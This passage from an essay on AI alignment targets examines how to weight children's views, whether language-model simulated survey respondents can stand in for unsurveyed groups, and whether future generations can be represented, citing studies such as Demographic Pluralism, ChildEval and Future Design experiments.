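| Adults, with Demeny weights | (60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4) / 100 | 28% |
| Everyone, with children's own answers | (30 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.7) / 100 | 43% |

Giving the children's weight to their parents moved the target away from the children's views. Ignoring the children would have come closer to the true share, because on this question the other adults' views happen to be nearer to the children's than the parents' are.

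Demeny weights give the right result when parents and children agree. Suppose 80% of parents, 80% of children and 50% of other adults think a school should tell pupils when a program marks their work. The adults' unweighted answers give about 63% support, while Demeny weights give 68%, which is the figure for the whole population, children included.

The uneven weights slightly reduce precision, so a survey of 700 adults with this mixture would be as precise as one of 625 equally weighted people. A more serious objection is that the rule treats every child alike, so a parent gets the same extra half vote for a baby as for a 17-year-old who disagrees with her. Under Article 5, the parent's extra weight ought to shrink as the child grows. A developer could give parents extra weight only for children under seven and survey older children directly. Even then, a baby's parents could only give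 their judgement of the baby's interests.

### When protection and opinion conflict

Counting children's answers does not settle how a model should talk to a child. Hallitschke and colleagues cite a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 46% of 8-to-17-year-olds who read AI summaries in search engines believed they were always accurate. A model that matched that group's opinions would tell a child almost half the time that the summaries are always accurate.

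Homework is a harder case because children aren't simply mistaken in what they want. In a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students, which Hallitschke and colleagues also describe, some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with one that gave hints instead of complete solutions. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%. In a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot, while the group that got hints did about as well as students without one. In Estonia, which gave students an AI app designed to support learning, students complained about how many questions it asked them and kept using other platforms more often. If pupils' ratings were the reward signal, training would probably push a model towards the version that taught them less.

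Companionship raises the same difficulty. Teenagers in a study that Neugnot-Cerioli cites found a warm, friend-like chatbot more appealing, and this preference seemed stronger among those who were anxious or had poor relationships with family and friends. Feedback from teenagers would then favour such a chatbot, partly because of the teenagers it could harm most. Neugnot-Cerioli's consultations with experts suggest that adolescents need disagreement and embarrassment to learn how to get on with people, which an always-agreeable program doesn't provide. But she acknowledges that the long-term evidence is thin, so a rule against warmth is much less well supported than a rule against handing over homework answers.

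These examples are a reason not to use momentary approval as a target for anyone, rather than a reason to exclude children. Adults also reward chatbots that flatter them, and nobody concludes that adults should lose their say. But children have less experience to help them correct a bad habit, and adults are legally responsible for them. These differences justify more limits on what a model may do with a child, such as a rule that a tutoring program must not complete graded work. Those limits should hold no matter how many children vote against them.

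Protective rules can also harm children, and the adults who impose them do not bear that harm. A 15-year-old who is afraid of her father may want to ask a chatbot what would happen if she told a teacher. If adults alone design the rules, they may have the chatbot refuse the subject or notify her parents, and neither would protect her from her father. Those adults probably never needed such a conversation when they were children. According to an American survey cited by Hallitschke and colleagues, 49% of children report using AI for advice and 37% report confiding in it, so such conversations are unlikely to be rare.

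Rules that children find useless fail to protect them. In the same survey, more than half of the children who had a child-centred AI platform mostly used a different one. The designers of the Estonian students' app need to know about the students' complaints, because a pupil who switches to an ordinary chatbot loses the app's protections, but the complaints do not show that the app should stop asking questions.

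Adults should therefore overrule children only to prevent a specific harm for which they have evidence, and should ask children how any resulting rule works in practice. The evidence for the homework rule meets that standard, but a blanket refusal to discuss family violence does not, since silence may leave the child in more danger. Adults should need stronger evidence as children get older, so a limit that makes sense for an eight-year-old may be indefensible for a 17-year-old.

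### Children as designers and testers

Young children who would struggle with a questionnaire can show what they want from AI by building it. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 children aged seven to nine, at five American elementary schools, a tool called ToyTalk. Each child chose a familiar toy, described its job, personality and rules, and talked to a chatbot that played it. Permission was easy to get in this setting, as only one of the 78 families whose children attended the summer programme refused to take part in the research.

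Among the 71 children whose designs the researchers could classify, 41% gave the toy a job helping or looking after people. About 68% wanted it to be kind, happy or otherwise warm, and few mentioned intelligence. Their rules were mostly moral. In 58% of the designs the toy must not be rude, swear or bully, and in 38% it must not hurt anyone. These are sensible rules for a chatbot, and adults would write much the same ones, which may be because teachers led the sessions and the children worked from lists of suggested words. A seven-year-old who writes "no bad words" at school may be repeating the school's rule.

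The conversations are better evidence of what children think for themselves. Xiao and colleagues classed 1,541 of the children's 2,539 messages as tests of the toy. A third of the tests were about who the toy was, and others checked what it knew, what it could do and whether it remembered what the child had told it. Some of the tests followed teachers' suggestions. When a toy gave a wrong or inconsistent answer, the children usually corrected it, persisted or tried again, but few went back to change its settings. A developer who wants to learn from children of this age would have to read the conversations and make the changes for them.

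Feedback datasets contain almost no prompts that are known to come from children, and safety tests for young users do not always fill the gap. In *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote or adapted many of the questions attributed to children. ToyTalk's logs contain thousands of real messages, but they come from only 68 children, all talking to a toy. We cannot tell from these logs what the same children would ask a chatbot at home, without a teacher in the room.

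## Can a language model stand in for people who were not asked?

Interviewing hard-to-reach people is expensive, and interviewing infants is impossible. But a language model will answer almost any survey question in seconds as whatever kind of person the prompt describes. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a member of some group would.

The idea spread in 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, backstories based on real survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits them with showing that such prompts can reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. The respondents had supplied the backstories, so the model only had to guess their opinions. Simulating people who never took part in a survey is harder, because someone must also decide what kinds of people they are and how many there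 are of each.

### From population statistics to answers

Wu and colleagues at Amazon designed Demographic Pluralism, published in September 2026, for questions and countries without survey data. One of their examples is a question for Belgians about whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union.

They divide the population by age and gender, and a language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter. For the Belgian question it chose education and religion. They then estimate the size of each group by multiplying published shares:

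w(group) = P(age and gender) × P(education) × P(religion)

This assumes the traits are independent, for example that Christians and Muslims are equally likely to have a degree. Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a degree make up an estimated 11.2% of the population. A language model then removes combinations it rates as implausible, and the researchers rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. The Belgian example has 29 groups left.

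The filter can remove people who exist. The Belgian list includes Muslims under 65 without a degree, but no Muslims with a degree and none aged 65 or over. Muslims under 65 with a degree are about 2% of the population by the method's own calculation, and the filter kept several smaller groups. The Muslim share of the simulated population falls from about 6% to 2.5%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude valid minority groups.

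For each remaining group, a model invents a typical member and writes several opinions they might hold. For example, it invents Pieter, a Christian graduate, and writes two opinions for him. The first is that Germany dominates decisions at the expense of smaller countries, and the second is that its influence is about right. Another model reads each opinion with the survey question and gives a probability for every answer option. The researchers average these probabilities within each group and then across groups. Pieter's two opinions count equally because nobody knows how many real Christian graduates hold each one.

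### Results against real surveys

Wu and colleagues compared the simulated shares with 28,763 real results from GlobalOpinionQA, each for one question in one country. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and rises as they diverge. If 40% of people say yes and a model says yes 70% of the time, the distance is about 0.26 (using base-2 logarithms).

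| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers for the country as a whole | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' texts | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted by size | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted equally | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

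Demographic Pluralism beat the alternatives with all four models, but its errors were still large. Much of the improvement came from writing several opinions per group. With only one opinion per group, the average distance from real subgroups' answers rose from 0.267 to 0.381.

The last two rows of the table show that the method did slightly better when it ignored the size of the groups. This is awkward for a method that starts from population statistics. In the Belgian example, equal weighting gives Christian male graduates under 65 less than a third of the influence their share of the population would give them. The smallest group, about 0.016% of the population, gets more than 200 times the influence its share would give it. Wu and colleagues found that the guesses tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size tends to give more influence to worse guesses.

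The method also outperformed competing methods in rich, middle-income and poor countries, and the older methods' errors did not rise consistently as countries became poorer. This is the best evidence that simulation could help where surveys are scarce. But the researchers could check individual groups only where individual survey answers were public, which was the case for 79% of the groups. The rest were in 17 countries without such data.

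The simulation also barely represents the people who were not asked. Its younger age band runs from 15 to 64, so it leaves out children under 15 and does not distinguish a 16-year-old from a 60-year-old. Its traits do not include whether someone is offline, can read or speaks a particular language. It puts people with no schooling in the same category as those who finished lower secondary school. Wu and colleagues warn that the method should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities.

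### Typical errors

Simulated respondents tend to give safe, middle answers. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models a real person's demographic profile and had them predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. On the researchers' own survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were each right 47% of the time. But GPT-4o scored only 22% and DeepSeek-R1 only 7% on F1, which here weights every answer option equally and so penalises models that ignore the rarer ones. Lin and colleagues attribute such scores to models choosing the midpoint for nearly everyone. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, GPT-4o was right only 33% of the time.

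Williams and colleagues found the same lack of variety in a small model told to answer as a member of a group. Its answers often collapsed into a single stereotypical one. OpinionGPT, whose add-ons were trained on each group's online posts, often overstated the disagreement within groups instead.

Williams and colleagues also measured how well the simulations reproduced the links between answers. In real data, for example, groups that put more weight on family may also put more weight on respect for authority. The researchers calculated this link for every pair of 175 questions, using the average answers of ten groups, and compared the real pattern with the simulated one. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. Two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.999 against each other, while the prompted model scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. Because the test used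 group averages, it cannot show whether the models combine opinions correctly for individuals.

When a language model simulates survey respondents, stereotyping can exaggerate the differences between groups and reduce the variety within them. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research* (2026) describes research in which simulated respondents based on GPT-3.5 overstated Americans' hostility across party and racial lines about sevenfold. Pew Research Center, which has simulated respondents only as an experiment, reports that studies have found that simulated respondents stereotype people, disagree too little and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

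Accuracy also tends to be lower for people who write little online. In Williams and colleagues' study, OpinionGPT represented older people and people from the Middle East less well than most other groups. Describing the person in the prompt does not reliably help. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) found that language models' values were generally closer to those of younger Americans, and that stating an age in the prompt brought no improvement in eight of 13 subject areas. They tested models that are now old.

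Training on real answers helps much more. Lin and colleagues trained three small models on hundreds of thousands of survey records and then on their own survey. Accuracy on that survey rose to about 55%, and the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real shares fell from about 2 to under 0.07. In a separate test based on interviews, the gains were largest for people in the countryside, people aged 76 and over, the self-employed and people on low or middle incomes. That test used only 161 interviews, so it can have included few people over 75. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of data causes much of the error, and that answers from the groups concerned can reduce it.

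### Do newer models do better?

Most of these tests used models that were small or old by the autumn of 2026, but newer models have similar faults. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, answer a 68-question survey about work using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The real answers came from 263 people. Lithuanian has under three million native speakers, and the researchers class it as a low-resource language.

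Researchers scored how well each model reproduced the answers, the links between them and the differences between groups, on a scale where 1 is best. The best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical model that did not process language, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. Newer releases were not consistently better than older ones.

The simulated respondents also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of an employee's answers averaged 1.19 points for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones. Seven of the indirect effects tested, in which one factor influences another through a third, were absent from the real data, but four of these appeared in the simulations. The simulations did get some differences between people about right. Changing only the job role in a profile shifted the answers by about as much as the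 real gap between managers and other staff. That may be enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction of a difference.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three models from 2026: Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small. They did not always beat a simple method based on how similar the questions are in meaning. The questions covered a narrow subject and were all in English, so the result may not hold for other surveys.

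A model's answers may match a poll only because the model has seen the results. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness* (2026) cites Doudkin's argument that agreement with published figures cannot show whether a model is simulating respondents or estimating the population's figures directly. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports results consistent with this concern. One system they tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Newer and larger models did not help. A question about how a chatbot should treat people who cannot read is much more like those newer questions than like presidential approval. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing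 that models are a poor substitute.

### When models supply the missing opinions

Simulated respondents are proxies, so they improve a target only if their error about the missing people is smaller than the gap between missing and covered people. In the example of benefit applications, 60% of online adults say yes, as would 40% of the 30% of adults who are offline. A model that has read little by offline people might guess 57% for them. The target becomes

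0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.591

The true figure is 54%, so the simulation has corrected less than one point of a six-point error. But the dataset now appears to cover every adult. Before the simulation, anyone who read its description could see that 30% of adults were missing.

If a developer trains a second model to match the 59.1%, that model would pass any test built from the same simulated respondents. If the second model then supplies opinions for a third, the guess about offline people spreads and becomes harder to trace. This is circular, because developers simulate a group when models lack information about it, and that lack of information makes the simulation unreliable. Only a comparison with the answers of real offline people can show whether the guess is right.

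Simulations based on people's own detailed accounts of themselves are more accurate and less distorted, according to work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Someone has to collect those accounts first, so this approach helps with follow-up questions to people who have already taken part in research, but not with people whom nobody has approached.

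### Correcting a simulation with real interviews

Simulating more people does not remove a model's error. If 40% of offline adults would answer yes to a question but 55% of 10,000 simulated ones do, the usual margin of error is about one point, which is too narrow to include the true share. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers used so that the margin stays wide enough to include it. When a model is badly wrong about a group, the limit is only a few answers.

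A small random sample of real people can do more, because it shows how far the model is off. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues called this approach prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to older survey methods that combine a real sample with a model's predictions. The corrected estimate is

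estimate = S_all + (R − S_same)

Here S_all is the share of yes answers among all the simulated people, R is the share among the people interviewed, and S_same is the share when the model simulates the interviewed people from their profiles.

Suppose that interviewers question 200 randomly chosen offline adults and 41% say yes. The model, given the same 200 people's profiles, says yes for 56%. It is 15 points too high for people whose answers are known, so the correction takes 15 points off the figure for all 10,000:

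0.55 + (0.41 − 0.56) = 0.40

The correction removes the model's average error, however large, but the simulation is still not very useful. If the model's answers match the real ones for 75% of the 200 people, the standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the interviews alone, so the 10,000 simulated people add as much precision as eight more interviews would. If they match for only 60%, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the model.

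PPI++, an extension of the method, avoids this by giving the simulated figures less weight when they predict poorly. In the 75% case it would give them about half weight, making the 200 interviews as informative as about 280. Saving 80 interviews matters when each one means travelling to a village. But the saving depends on how well the model predicts individuals, and Lin and colleagues found general-purpose models weak at this.

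The people interviewed must be a random sample of the group. If only phone owners are interviewed, the method corrects the simulation towards phone owners. The people interviewed must also answer the question being simulated, since a model that is 2 points off on one question may be 12 points off on another. When there are too many questions to ask everyone all of them, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* suggests dividing a fixed number of interviews among the questions before fieldwork starts, with more for those where the model's errors are likely to be hard to correct.

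### Synthetic children

For young children, developers have mostly used simulation without any such correction. *ChildEval* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the telecoms company China Mobile, presents 29,000 profiles of children aged three to six, all written by the language model Qwen2.5-72B. One describes a five-year-old boy who likes technology and builds vehicles and robots from Lego. The researchers then generated preferences for each child, which could fit the profile, contradict it or be unrelated to it, and kept 46,000 after removing near-duplicates.

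ChildEval tests whether a chatbot notices a child's preference and acts on it. An imaginary child either states the preference in one sentence or reveals it over a conversation of six to ten turns. After some unrelated conversation, the child raises a subject related to the preference. Qwen2.5-72B judges whether the reply respects the preference and whether it is warm, easy to follow, lively and good at keeping a child talking. People who checked 600 examples agreed with its judgments about preferences 89% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, respected stated preferences in 78.7% of cases, and in 89.1% when it also received the child's profile.

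These scores are useful evidence of a chatbot's memory and tact, since a chatbot that forgets an invented child's fear of dogs would probably forget a real child's too. But they are not evidence of what children want, because no child took part. Luo and colleagues warn against reading the benchmark as an estimate of real-world distributions. About 22% of the preferences concern music, dance, painting and crafts, but that reflects the designers' list of topics and the generating process, not how many four-year-olds like to paint. According to the data notes for *ChildEval*, the researchers made the data mainly for Chinese children and translated them into English with the same Qwen model.

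Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on these data, and its scores improved. Since Qwen2.5-72B both generated the simulated children and graded the replies, some of the gain could come from fitting that model's portrayal of small children.

Researchers also use synthetic children to test models' safety. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) generated 560 profiles of children and adults and had a model with weak safeguards play the users in conversations of up to five turns. Xing and colleagues based their profiles on child development research and advice from child psychologists. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, simulated children aged seven to 11. Models' scores rose by 9% to 47% when the prompt hinted that a child was speaking, and by a further 10% to 30% when the instructions gave the age.

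Using invented children is easier to justify in a safety test than in an opinion-based target. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to an invented child, it has a flaw whether or not a real child ever sends that message. But a chatbot that scores well may still be unsafe with children, because real children may say things that no adult or model put in the test.

Luo and colleagues say they relied on synthetic data because recording young children on a large scale is ethically and legally difficult and suitable public data is lacking. Some recordings do exist. *From Caregiver–Child Dialogue to Persona-Consistent LLMs* describes about 60,000 natural conversations between Chinese children and their caregivers. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) compared simulated speech with CHILDES, a collection of real transcripts. Like real children, the simulated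 children used longer sentences and more abstract words at older ages. Researchers can use such recordings to check whether a simulated four-year-old talks like a real one, but not to learn whether real four-year-olds would want a chatbot to keep their secrets.

### Which simulations can anyone check?

Researchers can check simulations of offline adults and adults who cannot read by having interviewers ask a random sample of them the same questions. They can also check simulations of people who speak low-resource languages, once someone has translated the questions and can conduct the interviews. The Lithuanian test is one such check, though it covered only employees who answered online. A simulation remains untested until someone collects real answers, which do not exist for some groups in Demographic Pluralism's 17 countries without public individual data.

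Children can answer simple questions from about age seven, so researchers can compare their answers with a language model's simulated ones and correct for the difference. Younger children cannot answer surveys, so researchers can compare a simulation only with what the children say and do. People not yet born have no answers or behaviour to compare with a simulation, so researchers could not use any sample to show that it is wrong.

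## Can people who do not exist yet have a share in the target?

Suppose a survey could reach all 8 billion people now alive, and 60% of them said yes to some question. Suppose also that another 80 billion people will live after them, which would take about 600 years at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year. A developer who wants the target to reflect everyone, living and future, has a reference population of 88 billion and a missing share of 91%. If all the future people would say no, the true share of yes is

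4.8 / 88 ≈ 5%

and if they would all say yes, it is

(4.8 + 80) / 88 ≈ 96%

So a survey that reached every living person would leave the target almost completely open.

A developer could guess how the future people would answer, but that guess would make up 91% of the target. Guessing that 30% of them would say yes would mean training the model towards 33%, while guessing 70% would mean training it towards 69%. If a tenth of the living changed their answer from no to yes, either target would rise by less than one percentage point.

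The figure of 80 billion is a guess. If only 8 billion more people live, the bounds are 30% and 80%. If 800 billion do, the bounds are 0.6% and 99.6%. In *Representing the Future*, the political theorist Campos (2020) notes that the future spans so many generations that people not yet born would always have an overwhelming majority. In a vote that counted everyone equally, the living would lose whenever those speaking for future people disagreed with them.

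### Giving later people less weight

Economists often count a later cost or benefit for less than a present one, using a discount rate r that sets how quickly its value falls with each year of delay. A developer could treat people the same way, counting each living person as 1 and someone born t years from now as 1 / (1 + r)^t. If 130 million people are born every year without end, their combined weight is 0.13 / r billion. If 60% of living people say yes to a survey question, the discount rate determines how far that result can settle the weighted opinion of living and future people together.

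| Discount rate per year | Future people's share of the weight | Bounds on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 52% to 66% |
| 3% | 35% | 39% to 74% |
| 1% | 62% | 23% to 85% |
| 0% | Approaches 100% | 0% to 100% |

At a discount rate of 10% a yes majority is certain, but at 3% it is not. A developer may not be able to learn the right rate by asking living people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which measured rates ran from −6% to infinity. At an infinite rate, people not yet born count for nothing, and at −6% each generation counts for more than the last. Some of that variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rate.

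The studies mostly measure how people value their own gains and losses over time. Someone who would rather have £100 today than £110 next year has not said that a child born next year matters less than one born today. A developer who applied a discount rate from these studies to future people would be weighting them by how impatient living people are.

A better argument for a small discount is that later people may never exist. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, discounting future births at 0.1% a year would give their expected number, about 130 billion. But people not yet born would then hold 94% of the weight, so the bounds would again be too wide to use.

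### Which people will exist, and what they will think

Tännsjö argues that policies change who is born, and so leave nobody in the distant future worse off. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.

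A widely used chatbot could easily change who is born. People ask chatbots about dating, contraception and whether to take a job in another city, and even a small change in when a couple conceives results in a different child. Two versions of a model would therefore lead to two different future populations, and a developer who wanted to match the opinions of "future people" would have to specify which population.

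Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been, so he did not conclude that we may do as we like. This comparison doesn't depend on who the people are, so a developer can still care about future people's interests. Their opinions might also still be usable if both possible populations would give roughly the same answers, but the model may also change those answers.

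Baumann imagines a world divided between a Red and a Blue ideology, in which the present generation can make either one permanent. Later people will hold whichever ideology it chooses and will approve of the choice, so we cannot use their approval to decide between the two.

Even partial influence can mislead a developer. Suppose that 40% of the next generation would say yes to a question if left alone, and that growing up with a model moves that share halfway to the model's. A model trained to say yes 60% of the time would raise their share to 50%. A survey would then show a gap of 10 points between the model and its users, although the model is 20 points away from what they would have thought without it. If the influence were complete, the survey would show no gap, whatever target the developer had picked.

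Baumann recognises that propaganda or brainwashing could win future people's approval, and suggests also considering their well-being and whether their judgements are really their own. Both would help to identify Baumann's worst cases. But someone living now has to decide what counts as a person's own judgement, and few people call it brainwashing when parents, schools and newspapers shape the next generation's opinions, as they always have.

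### Can anyone represent them?

Campos argues that nobody can represent future people politically, even if we knew how many there will be. On this view, a representative has duties to particular people and gives them a voice of their own. Someone claiming to represent people who will live centuries from now would have to invent both the people and their voice, and so could make them say anything.

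A body can resemble the people it is meant to represent and still lack authority to act for them, as a school council might even if it included teachers, pupils and parents in the right proportions. Campos thinks official appointment does not solve this problem either. The political theorist Michael Rose argues that officials whom the present political system authorises to speak for future people are still bound to those people. Campos replies that the duty exists only because present law created it, so the officials represent the present system. Israel's parliament abolished its commission for future generations, which gives this reply some force.

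Campos would still take future interests into account through children, who must obey today's law and will live with its consequences for decades. A girl born today has an interest in growing up able to use her rights as a citizen. A boy born the day before she turns 18 will have the same interest, and a rule that protects her now will protect him too if it is still in force. Campos would have elected officials represent children, without giving children a vote or their parents extra ones.

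This argument works well for interests that every child shares, such as learning to reason without a chatbot's help. It gives less protection against harms that begin after today's children have died. For example, no living child needs a waste store to stay sealed for 300 years, so the argument could cover that case only if each generation renewed the rule. It also does not extend to opinions, since the boy may disagree with the girl about everything once both are old enough to answer a survey.

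Byskov and Hyams would choose representatives for future people by asking whom those people would probably approve of. On climate policy, they would let communities already harmed by climate change speak for future people. They compare this with substituted judgement in medicine, although a relative can draw on a patient's past and future people have none. They would choose different representatives for each issue. On AI, the nearest equivalent to the harmed communities might be people whose benefit claims a computer program has already rejected.

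They also answer the objection that such representatives would favour the future over the present, arguing that institutions should settle the balance of power between generations. A developer could do this, and avoid the problem of numbers, by reserving a fixed share of the target, say 10%, for representatives of the future, however many people that future holds. If 60% of the living say yes, the target would lie between 54% and 64%, depending on how the representatives answer. That range would be usable, but no survey can show that the share should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Byskov and Hyams mention scholars who would give future people a larger say than the living on climate policy, because they will bear more of the damage.

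Future people might prefer a charming liar to an honest advocate, as voters sometimes do. Byskov and Hyams reply that we would still have reason to appoint whoever would serve future people better, which suggests that their argument depends mostly on interests rather than acceptance. This reply applies the best-interests standard, so the representative's answers could not count as future people's opinions.

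Baumann makes a broader case for giving future people some form of representation. Earlier generations practised slavery without asking what later ones would think of it, and people may one day condemn today's factory farms as strongly. A model that reproduces present opinion would also reproduce its blind spots. Baumann also describes concern for the future as cooperation across time, since we would have wanted earlier people to consider us. But he concedes that later generations may be no wiser or kinder than we are, and might use greater power to cause more suffering.

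The slavery example is a good reason to ask whether later people might condemn a practice, but a poor reason to give them a percentage. An English slaveholder asked in 1780 to fill in a survey on behalf of people in 2026 would probably have given his own opinions.

### Speaking as a descendant

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people decide differently when someone in the room speaks for those who come after them. Students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan played a game in chains of five groups, with three students in each group. The first group chose between ¥3,600 (option A) and ¥2,700 (option B) and divided the money among its members. Choosing A reduced both amounts by ¥900 for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. Each group could see its predecessors' choices.

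The 180 players formed 12 chains of groups. In seven chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although this "imaginary future generation" was paid from the same pot as the other two members. These groups chose the sustainable option B in 21 of 35 decisions (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) in the other five chains.

The appointed member also seems to have influenced the other two. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the ordinary members in those groups favoured B, compared with 28% of members in groups with nobody in the role. Discussions lasted nearly six minutes on average with an appointed member and three and a half without. The role mattered most where at least one member had scored as selfish or competitive on a separate test. Among these groups, 13 of 21 with an imaginary descendant chose B, compared with none of the 9 without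 one. When all three members had scored as cooperative, the figures were 8 of 14 and 7 of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because groups in the same chain saw earlier choices and faced their consequences, so only the 12 chains are independent. Only one of the seven chains with an imaginary descendant chose B all five times, and 10 of the 33 descendants whose final view the researchers could identify favoured A. Kamijo and colleagues add that the players were Japanese students instructed by professors, so some may have done what they thought was expected. Players could also see the later groups sitting in the waiting room.

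Every player knew that the later groups wanted more money. The experiment therefore shows that a spokesperson can make people care more about known interests, but not that a spokesperson can know what people in 2126 will think about a chatbot that imitates the dead.

The researchers have since used the method, called Future Design, outside the laboratory. They ask some residents of a town to speak as a future generation and others to speak for the present, and the two sides then agree on a plan. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attempt at this, in a Japanese municipality. Kobayashi, in *Future Design Research*, describes work that began in 2015 on a plan for the town of Yahaba that runs to 2060. Until residents in 2060 can judge whether their stand-ins understood them, a town plan can show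 only how speaking as a future generation changes the discussion.

Reading a message from the future seems to have less effect than having a spokesperson for future people take part in the discussion. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed future person, or one presented as coming from their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

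This result matters for Byskov and Hyams, who expect empathy to make representatives act for future people. It does not refute them, because a letter is a much weaker experience than losing a home to a flood. But it shows that people can feel more empathy without acting differently, and a developer who used simulated descendants to move public opinion might achieve little.

Knowing that their choices affect later generations can change how people act, even if no one speaks for those generations. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, in which players shared a limited resource. Players who knew that their choices affected a future generation were more likely to use the resource sustainably. Moderate payments for restraint did not achieve this alone, but payments and awareness together worked best. A survey about spending or resources could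 easily tell respondents whom the decision will affect after them. The answers would still be the opinions of living people, and the wording would influence them, so a developer would have to report the wording.

### Rules by which the living restrain themselves

Living people can also protect later ones by how they combine their own votes. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with groups of five who shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

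When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group survived, and none lasted to the fourth group. In another 20 games, players voted on how much each person should take and everyone received the median of the five proposals, and all 20 pools survived throughout.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each player has a 68% chance of taking 10 units and a 32% chance of taking 20. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to drain the pool, so it survives only if all five show restraint:

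0.68^5 ≈ 15%

With a median vote, three restrained players out of five are enough to preserve the pool, and there is about an 81% chance of having at least three. Players with the same preferences preserve the pool five times as often as they do without a vote. Voting also reassured players who feared that others would take advantage of them, and the share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88%.

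Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial voting, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five.

A distributional target would lose this benefit. A model trained to match the individual players would recommend taking too much 32% of the time, in proportion to the minority who hold that view. If five players each consulted the model separately and followed its advice, the pool would again survive about 15% of the time. When a few people can ruin something for everyone who comes later, a rule chosen by majority protects future people better than accurately reproducing the spread of opinion.

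Unlike people making real decisions, the players in the experiment knew exactly how much they could safely take. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the safe total, each cut of 10 units reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, although voting still did much better than individual choice. Kamijo and colleagues point out that the method depends on the goodwill of the living, since a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

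### Predicting later opinion by testing on the past

If opinion changed predictably, a developer could at least forecast the views of the next generation or two. The changes can be large. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. A model that matched the 1996 figure would have been 44 points off by 2023. By comparison, leaving out offline Americans changed most of Pew's results by a point or less.

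The World Values Survey has completed seven waves since 1981, so researchers can test forecasts against later answers. They could choose a model whose training text ends before a wave began, so the text cannot include that wave's results. They could then have the model predict those results and compare its errors with those of two simple rules. One rule assumes no change and the other continues the latest trend. If the share of people answering yes rose from 40% to 46% between two waves, the rules predict 46% and 52% for the next. If the true figure is 50%, a model that predicted 47% would be more accurate than the first rule but less accurate than the second.

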